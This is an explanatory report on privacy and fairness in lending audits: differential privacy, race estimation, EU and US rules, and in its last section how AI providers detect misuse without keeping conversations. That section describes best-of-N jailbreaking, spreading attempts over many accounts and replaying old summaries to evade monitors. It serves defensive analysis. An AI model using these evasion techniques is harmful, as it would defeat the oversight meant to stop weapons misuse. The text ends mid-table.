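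In the differencing attack, the attacker would now subtract one noisy count from another. At ε = 0.5 per count, the difference has a standard deviation of 4 people, which is far too large to reliably reveal whether the woman who left had a loan.

### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose the bank approved 600 of 1,000 men (60%) and 25 of 50 women (50%). It publishes the group sizes exactly and adds noise to the two approval counts, so the noise protects each person's result but not the fact that they applied. Each person affects only one of the counts, so publishing both weakens privacy no more than publishing one.

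At ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people, which is 0.3 percentage points on the rate for 1,000 men but 5.7 points on the rate for 50 women. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people, or 28 points on the women's rate.

An auditor would face uncertainty even without the noise. If the 50 women are a sample of all the women who might apply, their approval rate has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true rate and n is the group size. At q = 0.5 this is about 7 points. The table compares this sampling error with the error from the noise, in percentage points, and adds a group of five with a true rate of 50%.

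| Group | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 0.5 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 50 women | 7.1 | 5.7 | 28 |
| 5 people | 22 | 57 | 283 |

At ε = 0.5, the audit of the women is less accurate but still usable. Sampling error and the added noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, raising the total error from 7.1 points to 9.1. The 10-point gap was already weak evidence of discrimination, since it could easily be chance. At ε = 0.1, the women's figure is nearly useless. Even for an auditor who cares only about these 50 women, and so has no sampling error, the noise would erase or reverse the gap about 30% of the time, compared with 4% at ε = 0.5. Neither setting gives a useful answer for five people.

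Larger groups help a great deal, because doubling a group halves the noise in its rate but reduces sampling error by only about 30%. From the formulas that Watson gives, the two errors are equal for a group with a 50% approval rate when

n = 8/ε²

which is 32 people at ε = 0.5 and 800 at ε = 0.1. In groups much larger than this, privacy costs an auditor very little. With 5,000 women, even the noise at ε = 0.1 would be only 0.3 points, against a sampling error of 0.7.

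The size of the smaller group limits how accurate an audit can be, whether or not anyone adds noise. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) gives a bound on how much data an audit of approval rates needs, and the bound applies to each group separately. Halving the error takes four times as many people in the smaller group. If that group is women, adding more men to the sample doesn't help.

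Repeating an audit is more of a problem. If the bank published fresh noisy counts for the same applicants every month, the noise would gradually average out. At 0.5 a month, ε totals 6 after a year, and the guarantee weakens from a factor of 1.65 to 403. Keeping the yearly total at 0.5 would mean adding noise of about 34 people each month, or 68 points on the women's rate. Auditing only new applicants each month avoids this because each person is counted in only one audit.

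Simulations also suggest that audits can work while protecting privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and one that predicts healthcare coverage, giving the auditor different kinds of data. Their summary of the results, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), reports that totals with random noise added for differential privacy can support accurate assessments on a range of fairness measures. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the real ones, did worse and tended to hide disparities. Individual records with some of the information removed could also mislead the auditor.

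Totals don't help an auditor find out why a disparity exists, though. Zaccour and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish the totals as a minimum, and to let auditors study the full records inside secure systems.

### When the model itself has to be private

A bank may also want to train its model with differential privacy, so that nobody can learn much about a past borrower by studying the model. But training a fair model requires information about borrowers' race or sex and whether they repaid, and differential privacy limits how much the model can depend on any one borrower's record.

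*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two demands can be incompatible. Its best-known theorem uses pure differential privacy, which is the definition given above with no exceptions, and a fairness standard called equal opportunity. Equal opportunity requires the model to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. The theorem shows that no learning method can guarantee both and still be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision, so the bank would have to lend to everybody or nobody.

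Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, later found a mistake in the proof. Cummings and colleagues had constructed a dataset on which a given model was supposed to be unfair, but they had miscalculated a conditional probability, and the model was in fact fair on it. Agarwal gave a new proof of a stronger theorem, which covers most common definitions of fairness. It goes like this:

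1. Suppose a private learning method has some chance of producing model h from one dataset. Changing one record can divide that chance by at most e^ε, so it can't become zero.
2. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time. The method must therefore have some chance of producing h from every dataset.
3. If the method guarantees a fair model every time, then h has to be fair on every possible dataset.
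4. Suppose h is not constant. Then there is a description of someone in one group whom it refuses and a description of someone in the other group whom it approves. Imagine a dataset made up entirely of people who fit these two descriptions, in which most of the refused people would repay and most of the approved people would not. On this dataset h approves none of the good borrowers in the first group and all of them in the second, so it is grossly unfair.

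Only constant models are left. Accepting approximate fairness doesn't help by itself, because the gap in step 4 is 100 percentage points, and the proof would still hold if a bank tolerated a gap of 99. Weakening the privacy doesn't help either, because the theorem holds for any finite ε, even a million. The proof only requires that an event that is possible on one dataset is also possible on any other.

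This also suggests a solution, which is to let the learning method produce an unfair model very rarely. Cummings and colleagues proved in the same paper that a private method can be both accurate and approximately fair with high probability, and gave an efficient algorithm. The exponential mechanism, another standard tool that Watson describes, shows how this is possible. It gives every candidate model a score u, which here could reward accuracy and penalise unfairness. If one person's record can change a score by at most 1, the mechanism picks each model with probability proportional to e^(εu/2). Every model can still be picked, as step 1 requires, but at ε = 0.5, a model that scores 100 points below the best one is about 70 billion times less likely to be picked.

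Another way out is to relax the privacy requirement slightly. Approximate differential privacy adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition. A model can then have a tiny chance of being produced from one dataset and no chance from its neighbour, so step 1 fails. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two learning algorithms that combine this kind of privacy with equalized odds, a stricter standard that also requires equal error rates among people who would not repay. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that these algorithms don't contradict the theorem, which covers only δ = 0. Agarwal also suggests promising fairness only on realistic datasets, which would exclude the population in step 4 because no bank will ever meet it.

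Making a model both private and fair lowers accuracy more for some kinds of model than for others. Watson reproduces an experiment by Pannekoek and Spigler on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. An ordinary neural network was right 84.1% of the time, with a gap of 13 percentage points between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. A private and fair version was right 83.0% of the time, with a gap of 5 points. For logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, the same change almost closed the gap but cut accuracy from 83.8% to 74.9%.

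Fairness and accuracy can conflict even without a privacy requirement. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some populations, no classifier that satisfies exact equal opportunity is more accurate than a constant classifier. Than (2026) proves a broader result about error rates in *No-Free-Fairness*. If even the best possible model would err on 20% of one group, then a model with equal error rates across groups must err on at least 20% of everyone. Than also shows that limited data can produce disparities even when a perfectly fair and accurate model exists.

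### The words that make a conflict formal

The impossibility proofs all depend on absolute requirements. Dalenius's standard allows no leakage, and Agarwal's theorem requires a model to be fair every time, on every dataset. A law requiring the bank to publish its exact approval rates would be similarly absolute, and so formally incompatible with differential privacy at any ε. If the law allowed an error of one percentage point, a bank with enough applicants could satisfy both.

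The US government recently created a formal conflict of this kind. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to any statistical product. They must instead make their figures coarser, for example by rounding or merging categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

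A method without randomness can be differentially private only if it publishes the same thing whatever the data. Agarwal's proof starts with two datasets that lead to different publications and changes one into the other a record at a time. At some step, changing a single record changes the publication, so the probability of the old result drops from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows. The same drop occurred when rounding turned 25 into 30 and 24 into 20.

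The Census Act forbids publications from which someone could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied, but it doesn't mention ε. Coarse enough figures can meet that requirement, so the agencies' legal conflict is practical, and they will have to publish less detail. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges that there may be less data on small areas and small population groups. The new policy is meant to address complaints that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Dwork and the other signatories expect it to produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both.

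The complaint about accuracy is partly justified, as the audit of 50 women at ε = 0.1 shows. But coarsening is also risky, because the agency has to notice every combination of totals that reveals someone's data. In the brewery example, it could have blocked the calculation by withholding the total for publicly owned firms, if it had spotted the problem in time. Neither approach works well for very small groups, because the noise needed to protect five people obscures their approval rate, and merging them into a larger group removes it.

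The order covers only what the agencies themselves disseminate. Outside researchers who use confidential records in a federal research data centre may still add noise to their results if they state that the views are their own.

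## How can an organisation check for discrimination without recording race or sex?

An organisation that wants to avoid discrimination often starts by deleting race and sex from its data, so that no model can use them. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. It often fails, because other columns hold much of the same information. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) mentions a CV-screening tool that Amazon scrapped after it turned out to penalise experience with groups such as Women Who Code, which it could do without a column for sex.

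Deleting race or sex from the data can even create unfairness. Suppose a career break predicts trouble repaying a loan among men but not among women, because many of the women took the break to look after children. A model given each applicant's sex could ignore the break for women. Without that information, it has to give the break the same weight for everybody, so it will underrate women who took one.

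Deletion also makes any remaining discrimination hard to measure. The US tax authority, the IRS, does not record taxpayers' race. In 2023, researchers from Stanford and the US Treasury reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS was nevertheless auditing Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They gave a range because they had to estimate race from names and addresses.

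### What organisations have on file

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021). The interviewees worked on algorithmic fairness or knew the rules on using demographic data. Most worked for technology companies, and about 80% were in the US. The interviewers asked them to describe times when they had tried to use demographic data to look for bias.

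Almost everyone described getting the data as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had people's age and gender, and often used this data to look for bias. Few had direct access to data on race, except in employment, healthcare and occasionally finance. A product manager at a social media company said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" External consultants, and companies that sell algorithms to other businesses, usually had very little sensitive data of any kind.

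European privacy law often guided companies' lawyers, even in the US. That law gives special protection to data on race but not on gender or age, which helps explain the difference. Many companies were also reluctant to estimate race, partly because they worried that customers who requested a copy of their data might have a right to see the estimate.

The US government has had similar trouble. The Stanford researchers who found data problems at 21 of 25 federal agencies trace those problems to two laws. The Privacy Act limits what agencies can share with one another, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to get approval before collecting new information from the public. An agency without data on race therefore can't easily get it from another agency or start collecting it.

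Both studies rely on what organisations say about themselves. Andrus and colleagues found many of their interviewees through personal contacts and LinkedIn searches, so their results can't show how common each problem is across the industry. An agency that doesn't want to look for disparities may also find it convenient to blame its data.

### The EU widens an exception

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans most processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include race, religion, health and sexual orientation. In 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems, which generally include systems that judge creditworthiness. A provider is an organisation that develops a system or has one developed. A bank that built its own lending model could therefore use the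 exception, but a bank that bought one could not, because the law classed it as a deployer.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this provision with a broader one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. It covers providers and deployers of any AI system or model. They may process special categories of data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if they meet all of the following conditions:

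- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not send the data to other parties or give them access.
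- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
- It records why it needed these data and why no others would have worked.

For the organisations that gained the exception in 2026, the bias must also be of a kind likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They don't have to prove that such bias exists before looking for it, because the article refers to "possible biases".

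The European Commission's original proposal would have relaxed "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026), the board of national data protection regulators (EDPB) and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions (EDPS) supported the wider exception in principle but asked for the stricter wording back, and lawmakers restored it. The two bodies also wanted examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using such sensitive data, and the final law gives the example of tools that score applicants for public permits or licences. They also asked to limit the exception for lower-risk systems to cases where the potential harm from bias is "sufficiently serious", but the final text doesn't include that phrase.

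Article 4a lets these additional organisations check for bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to look for bias, and the European Union made the exception available early so they could prepare. Other companies can lawfully choose not to check.

The ban on giving other parties access may be a bigger weakness. Read literally, it stops a bank from handing its race data to an independent auditor, so outsiders would have to trust the bank's own analysis. It is also unclear whether the ban covers encrypted data or secret shares. If it does, it rules out some of the methods that best protect privacy.

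### The US drops a demand

In the US, a lender's duty to ask about race depends on the type of loan. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, a lender must ask people who want a mortgage to buy or refinance their main home about their race, ethnicity, sex, marital status and age. If they refuse, the lender must note their race, ethnicity and sex as best it can from their appearance or surname, including on a video call. When the same customer applies for a car loan, the lender generally may not ask about race.

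The CFPB lets a car lender ask applicants about their race or sex for a self-test. The lender must tell applicants that they don't have to answer, that it is checking its compliance with the credit discrimination law, and that it may not hold their answers against them. The results may be skewed, because the people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. Andrus and Villeneuve also note that a company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may make itself easier to sue.

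Since July 2026, car lenders have had less federal incentive to check for discrimination. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test. It still forbids neutral-looking criteria that stand in for race, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage a group. A machine-learning model can use such a stand-in without anyone at the lender intending it. Many of the roughly 64,500 public comments on the proposed rule opposed it, and some pointed out that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision.

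The bureau argued that the law's wording doesn't support the effects test and that the test encourages discrimination. A lender that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has to analyse its applicants' race, and might then adjust its policies to even out the numbers. This resembles the Federal Reserve's old argument that lenders who know applicants' race may misuse that information. The danger is real, but a lender that never compares its results by race can't tell whether its model is racially biased.

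Some lenders asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, partly because the guidance would be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation. Its refusal doesn't ban the practice, but a cautious lawyer may now advise lenders against it.

Mortgage lenders already have to collect data on race, and they still have a good reason to analyse it because they can face disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows such claims. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to withdraw its own regulations on them, which would leave the courts to decide when the claims succeed (Lehman, 2026, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*).

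State laws also matter, including for car loans. New Jersey recently issued detailed rules on disparate impact under a state law that covers lending, according to Mayer Brown's *Attention Lenders* (2026). LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois among the other states whose authorities may pursue such cases. Massachusetts has reached a settlement over a student lender's AI models, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

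State law can therefore still hold a New Jersey car lender responsible for a racial gap that federal law generally stops it from measuring directly. But Regulation B allows lenders to collect data that a state enforcement agency requires to monitor compliance with state law, so New Jersey could order car lenders to ask borrowers their race. The federal position could also change. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes a pending lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance to overturn the April rule.

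### Estimating race from surname and address

A lender that can't ask about race can estimate it. The usual method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed to study healthcare. It combines census figures on the race of people with a given surname, s, and on where people of each race live. For someone who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

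P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum in the denominator covers every racial group r′, and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose for simplicity that everyone is either Black or white. An applicant has a surname whose bearers are 40% Black and 60% white, so the odds that she is Black are 2 to 3. She lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black people and 0.01% of its white people. A Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live there, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, an estimated probability of 67%.

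The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only approximately true. The method also works poorly for people whose surnames and neighbourhoods are common across groups, and a surname taken through marriage may not indicate a person's race.

An analyst then has to turn the probabilities into an approval rate for each group. The analyst can set a threshold, such as 80%, count everyone who reaches it for a group as a member of that group, and discard everyone else. The applicant above would then drop out of the audit. Alternatively, the analyst can keep everyone and use the probabilities as weights, so she would count as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one.

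The choice can change the answer a lot. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of three districts and estimates race from the district alone. The last column of this table shows what the bank knows about its decisions, and the other two show the truth.

| District | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | All applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 351 of 900 | 49 of 100 | 400 of 1,000 |
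| Centre | 275 of 500 | 325 of 500 | 600 of 1,000 |
| South | 71 of 100 | 729 of 900 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Total | 697 of 1,500 (46.5%) | 1,103 of 1,500 (73.5%) | 1,800 of 3,000 |

The true gap is 27 percentage points. With an 80% threshold, the bank would treat everyone in North as Black and everyone in South as white, and would discard Centre. It would then find approval rates of 40% and 80%, a gap of 40 points. This estimate is too large because the bank would be comparing only the two most segregated districts, which also have the lowest and highest approval rates.

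The weighted method counts each applicant in North as 0.9 Black, each in Centre as 0.5 and each in South as 0.1. That gives estimated approval rates of (360 + 300 + 80)/1,500 = 49.3% for Black applicants and 70.7% for white applicants, a gap of 21 points. This estimate of the gap is too small because the method assumes that everybody in a district has the same chance of approval, but the bank approved Black applicants 10 points less often than white ones within each district.

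Jiahao Chen and colleagues explained both errors in 2019 in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, let Y be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let Z be the proxy. The error in the weighted estimate of the group's approval rate is

−E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] / P(A = 1)

The covariance measures how race and approval vary together among people with the same proxy. If race and approval are unrelated within each such group, the weighted estimate is correct. Here the covariance averages −0.0143 and half the applicants are Black, so the estimate for Black applicants is 2.9 percentage points too high. When Chen and colleagues tested the two methods on public mortgage data, with location as the proxy, thresholds generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the threshold, while weighting tended to understate it.

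A biased estimate can still be good evidence if the analyst knows which way the bias goes. The tax researchers relied on this when they took their lower figure of 2.9 from a weighted estimate and their upper figure of 4.7 from a method that errs in the opposite direction under conditions they could test.

Proxies are less useful in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information indirectly revealing someone's sexual orientation is special category data. A bank that uses surnames to estimate race is therefore probably processing such data too, and would need an exception such as Article 4a.

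### What proxies cannot settle

Without extra assumptions, Kallus, Mao and Zhou's result limits what any method can learn from proxies. Suppose n applicants share the same proxy value, m of them belong to the group, and the bank approved k of the n. The number of group members it approved must lie between

max(0, k + m − n) and min(k, m)

If 40 of a bank's 100 applicants are women and it approves 50 applicants, the women's approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. All 50 approvals could have gone to the 60 men, or 40 of them could have gone to the women. If 95 of the applicants are women instead, at most five approvals can have gone to men, so the bank must have approved between 45 and 50 women, a rate of 47.4% to 52.6%.

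The proxy has to work well for both women and men, because the audit has to measure the gap between women's and men's approval rates. Here, the bank could have approved all five men or none of them, so women could be 53 points ahead or 53 points behind.

Organisations often record first names, which can indicate sex. Suppose a bank approved 40 of 100 applicants with names held 95% by women, and 60 of another 100 with names held 5% by women. If those percentages hold exactly among the applicants, the bank approved 35 to 40 women in the first group and 0 to 5 in the second. In total, it approved 35 to 45 of the 100 women and 55 to 65 of the 100 men. The approval rate for women is therefore 10 to 30 percentage points lower, so the bank can be sure there is a gap without knowing any applicant's sex.

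The three districts are much less informative. By the same calculation, Black applicants could be anywhere from 67 points behind to 13 points ahead. A bank that reports a single estimate from such data hides most of the uncertainty, and a lawyer on either side could pick a method that gives a more favourable estimate.

More data of the same kind won't help, because it never includes race and decision for the same person. A modest sample that includes both would help, and the bank in the example wouldn't need to record every customer's race. With a random sample of 500 Black applicants and 500 white ones, it could estimate the gap in approval rates to within about 6 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. In practice some people would refuse to give their race, and the estimate would be less reliable if refusals were related to both race and approval.

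### Auditing hidden attributes

An organisation can also use randomised response, an old survey technique that lets people supply their race or sex without anyone learning it for certain. Each applicant tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they truthfully say whether they are a woman. If it lands tails, they toss again and let the second toss decide their answer. Each recorded answer then has a 75% chance of being true, so no single answer proves an applicant's sex.

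The bank can still estimate the totals. Suppose it approved 500 people and 225 of them are down as women. If w of the 500 are really women, the expected number of such answers is

0.75w + 0.25(500 − w) = 125 + 0.5w

Setting this equal to 225 gives w = 200. The extra randomness gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 19 women, so the technique works better for large groups. It also requires asking everyone a question that Regulation B bans.

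Encryption avoids the extra noise. Kilbertus and colleagues designed a scheme in which applicants split encrypted data about their race between a lender and a regulator. Together, the two can measure a gap, train a model that meets a fairness standard, and later check that a particular decision came from the model they approved. Without that check, the lender could submit one model to the regulator and use another on its customers.

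LinkedIn has combined several of these methods. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, a 2024 paper, describes an earlier version of its system. That version supplemented BISG with a small survey in which members stated their own race, and added noise to the encrypted system's results for differential privacy. The survey is important because encryption can't improve the estimates. If members' surnames and addresses are misleading indicators of their race, an encrypted audit will give the same misleading answer as an ordinary one.

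Outside auditors usually have less information. Many send test queries to a company's system, but these may not show what its real customers are like. *P2NIA*, a 2025 paper, proposes that the company instead release one privacy-protected dataset, such as a synthetic one, which the auditor can study without further queries. The company would not have to maintain a special interface, and the auditor would get a better idea of the real population.

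The value of synthetic data depends on how well they preserve the disparities the auditor is looking for. In the Oxford simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, synthetic data did worse than noisy totals, so an auditor offered synthetic data should also ask for noisy totals from the real records and compare the two. The same evidence could help a European organisation show, as Article 4a requires, that synthetic data would not be adequate.

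### Does collecting the data endanger the people it is meant to protect?

Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that collecting more data is always the answer. The simplest danger is that anyone who obtains a list of customers by race or sexual orientation can use it to discriminate, and governments may demand such lists. In the US, records of country of birth, language and contacts can help the authorities work out who lacks legal status and deport them.

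Other harms can occur even if nobody steals or misuses the list. A form may offer no category that fits, or a company may assign people to one they reject. A company may also take details that people gave for a fairness test and later use them for something else. Collecting the data can also harm whole groups. Companies may expand surveillance in the name of fairness, and those who choose the categories and the measure of bias decide what counts as unfair treatment, often without consulting the people concerned.

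One reply is that missing data harms the same groups. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and localities failed to record patients' race. Andrus and Villeneuve themselves recount that this obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved. A health agency can't direct help to a community if it doesn't know the community is being hit harder.

Another reply is that keeping race out of the files offers limited protection, because anyone with names and addresses can estimate it. Someone who wants to send predatory loan offers to Black neighbourhoods doesn't need a precise list, but an auditor who has to prove a ten-point gap may need accurate data. This argument is weaker for sexual orientation and immigration status, which are harder to guess from an address. A confirmed record is also much more dangerous than a rough guess for people whose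 safety depends on keeping such a fact secret.

Hiding individual answers reduces the risk of leaks and improper use, but it can't prevent harm that comes from totals. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson have documented that in 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in small areas, and that the army used them to plan their forced removal. The tables didn't need to name anyone, so a secure computation that released only those totals would have been just as useful to the army.

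Andrus and Villeneuve see promise in privacy-preserving methods, and in giving the groups concerned a say in how organisations collect and use the data. Those groups could, for example, decide which questions an audit may answer, who receives the results and when the data must be deleted. This would be slow, and a group's members may disagree about the risks. Organisations can also reduce the risks by collecting less data. To measure its approval gap, the car-loan bank needs a voluntary sample of perhaps a thousand people, held away from its loan officers and deleted afterwards. That exposes far fewer people than a permanent race field in every customer's file, though somebody must still delete the sample on time.

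## How can an AI provider detect misuse in conversations it may not keep?

A bank can delete its sample after measuring the approval gap because it knew in advance what it wanted to calculate. An AI provider has more reason to keep its customers' conversations, because one that looks innocent today may turn out next week to be a step in an attack. But providers promise many business customers zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request.

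Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security professional might ask either question for good reasons, but together they could mean that the person is planning a break-in.

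### Why a detector needs a memory

Suppose a detector forgets each request before it sees the next. It raises an alarm on request r with probability d(r), which can depend on nothing except r. Its hit rate is the average of d(r) over requests made in misuse, and its false-alarm rate is the average over harmless requests. Whatever function d is,

|hit rate − false-alarm rate| ≤ TV(M, H)

M and H are the distributions of single requests in misuse and in harmless use. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that M and H assign to any set of requests. If M and H are the same, the distance is zero, and the detector flags requests from harmless use as often as requests from misuse. No choice of detector changes this, because the inequality holds for every d.

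Suppose 1,000 customers ask only Houze's first question, 1,000 ask only the second, and 40 ask both. Ten of those 40 are attackers. A detector that keeps no record of earlier questions and flags everyone who asks the first will flag 1,040 people, about 1% of them attackers. A detector with a record of who asked the first question can flag only the 40 who also ask the second, a quarter of whom are attackers. Without that record, the provider could still stop the attacks by refusing to answer the first question, but then 1,030 innocent people would go without an answer.

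Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A provider that kept no record of earlier requests would be unable to tell that the 300 were related.

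The memory can be very small. Houze's example needs one bit per customer, recording whether they have asked the first question, and best-of-N needs a count of blocked requests. More generally, a detector can keep a running summary s and update it after each request with some fixed rule u:

s(new) = u(s(old), r)

A summary of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ histories, so its designer must decide in advance which differences to preserve. That works for known kinds of attack. When investigators discover a new kind, they want to ask new questions about old conversations, and a summary designed for other questions probably won't contain the answers. The pay-gap study in Boston had the same limitation.

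Attackers who use many accounts are harder to catch. If they send each of the 300 variations from a different account, every account's counter reaches only one. The provider then has to store enough about the content to recognise two versions of the same request.

Someone other than the provider can store the information a detector needs from earlier messages. Chat software often resends the whole conversation with each new message, so a detector can check all of it without storing anything. An attacker can get around this by starting a new conversation. The provider could also encrypt a running summary of the customer's activity, give it to the customer, and require it back with the next request. An attacker could then return an old copy from before the suspicious question. To detect that, the provider would have to keep at least a counter or a fingerprint of the latest summary for each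 account.

Whether ZDR formally conflicts with this kind of detection therefore depends on exactly what the provider promises. OpenAI promises not to retain prompts and responses, which still allows it to keep a short summary or have the customer store the data. If a provider promised that nobody would keep anything derived from a prompt, no procedure could both honour that promise and detect an attack made of requests that each look harmless.

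### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. It required all prompts and responses to be kept for 30 days, even for organisations that had zero data retention with its older models. Automated systems would look for patterns across the stored conversations. Anthropic's staff could not read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if, for example, the automated systems flagged it. A log that the reviewers could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would automatically delete conversations after 30 days, except those that were flagged or that the law required it to keep. *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026) reports that flagged content could be kept for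 up to two years.

Many customers objected. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that businesses that wanted to use Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, had to let Amazon send their prompts and the model's responses to Anthropic. Until then, data had stayed within Amazon's systems and the developers had never seen it. Chris Farris, a cloud-security researcher, argued that the change removed the main reason to use Bedrock. He also warned that US authorities could demand European companies' stored data from Anthropic. One healthcare user pointed out that US law lets them share patient records only with a company that has signed a particular kind of contract, which they had with Amazon but not with Anthropic.

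Some of these complaints come from Reddit comments, which don't show how widespread the problem was. But CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models. Anthropic later acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found retention difficult.

Microsoft was among the objectors. On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft was partly worried that an investigation of flagged data could expose its confidential information to a rival. The day before the Reuters report, GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, had announced that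 its customers could use Fable 5 and that the model required data retention.

Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June for an unrelated reason, a US export-control directive, and later restored them with the retention rule still in place. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but still considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

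### Leaving the logs with the customer

OpenAI took a different approach. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some threats show up only across several interactions, but proposed that customers keep the conversations on their own infrastructure. OpenAI's automated systems would analyse related interactions together and send OpenAI a short signal giving the category and severity of any problem, while the customer would get the full alert. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the conversations itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

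Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the evidence and the provider to keep only the alert.

Two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic moved most of the way towards OpenAI's position by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts under their encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and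 for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff review them.

EFS entered public beta in late November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that its alerts, which Anthropic calls Safety Cases, contain neither prompts nor responses. On Amazon Bedrock and on services that Google manages, the cloud company runs the detection, and the data stay in its environment. Microsoft's cloud was due to follow.

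This table compares Anthropic's original rule with the two later systems. The column for OpenAI describes the design it announced in August.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
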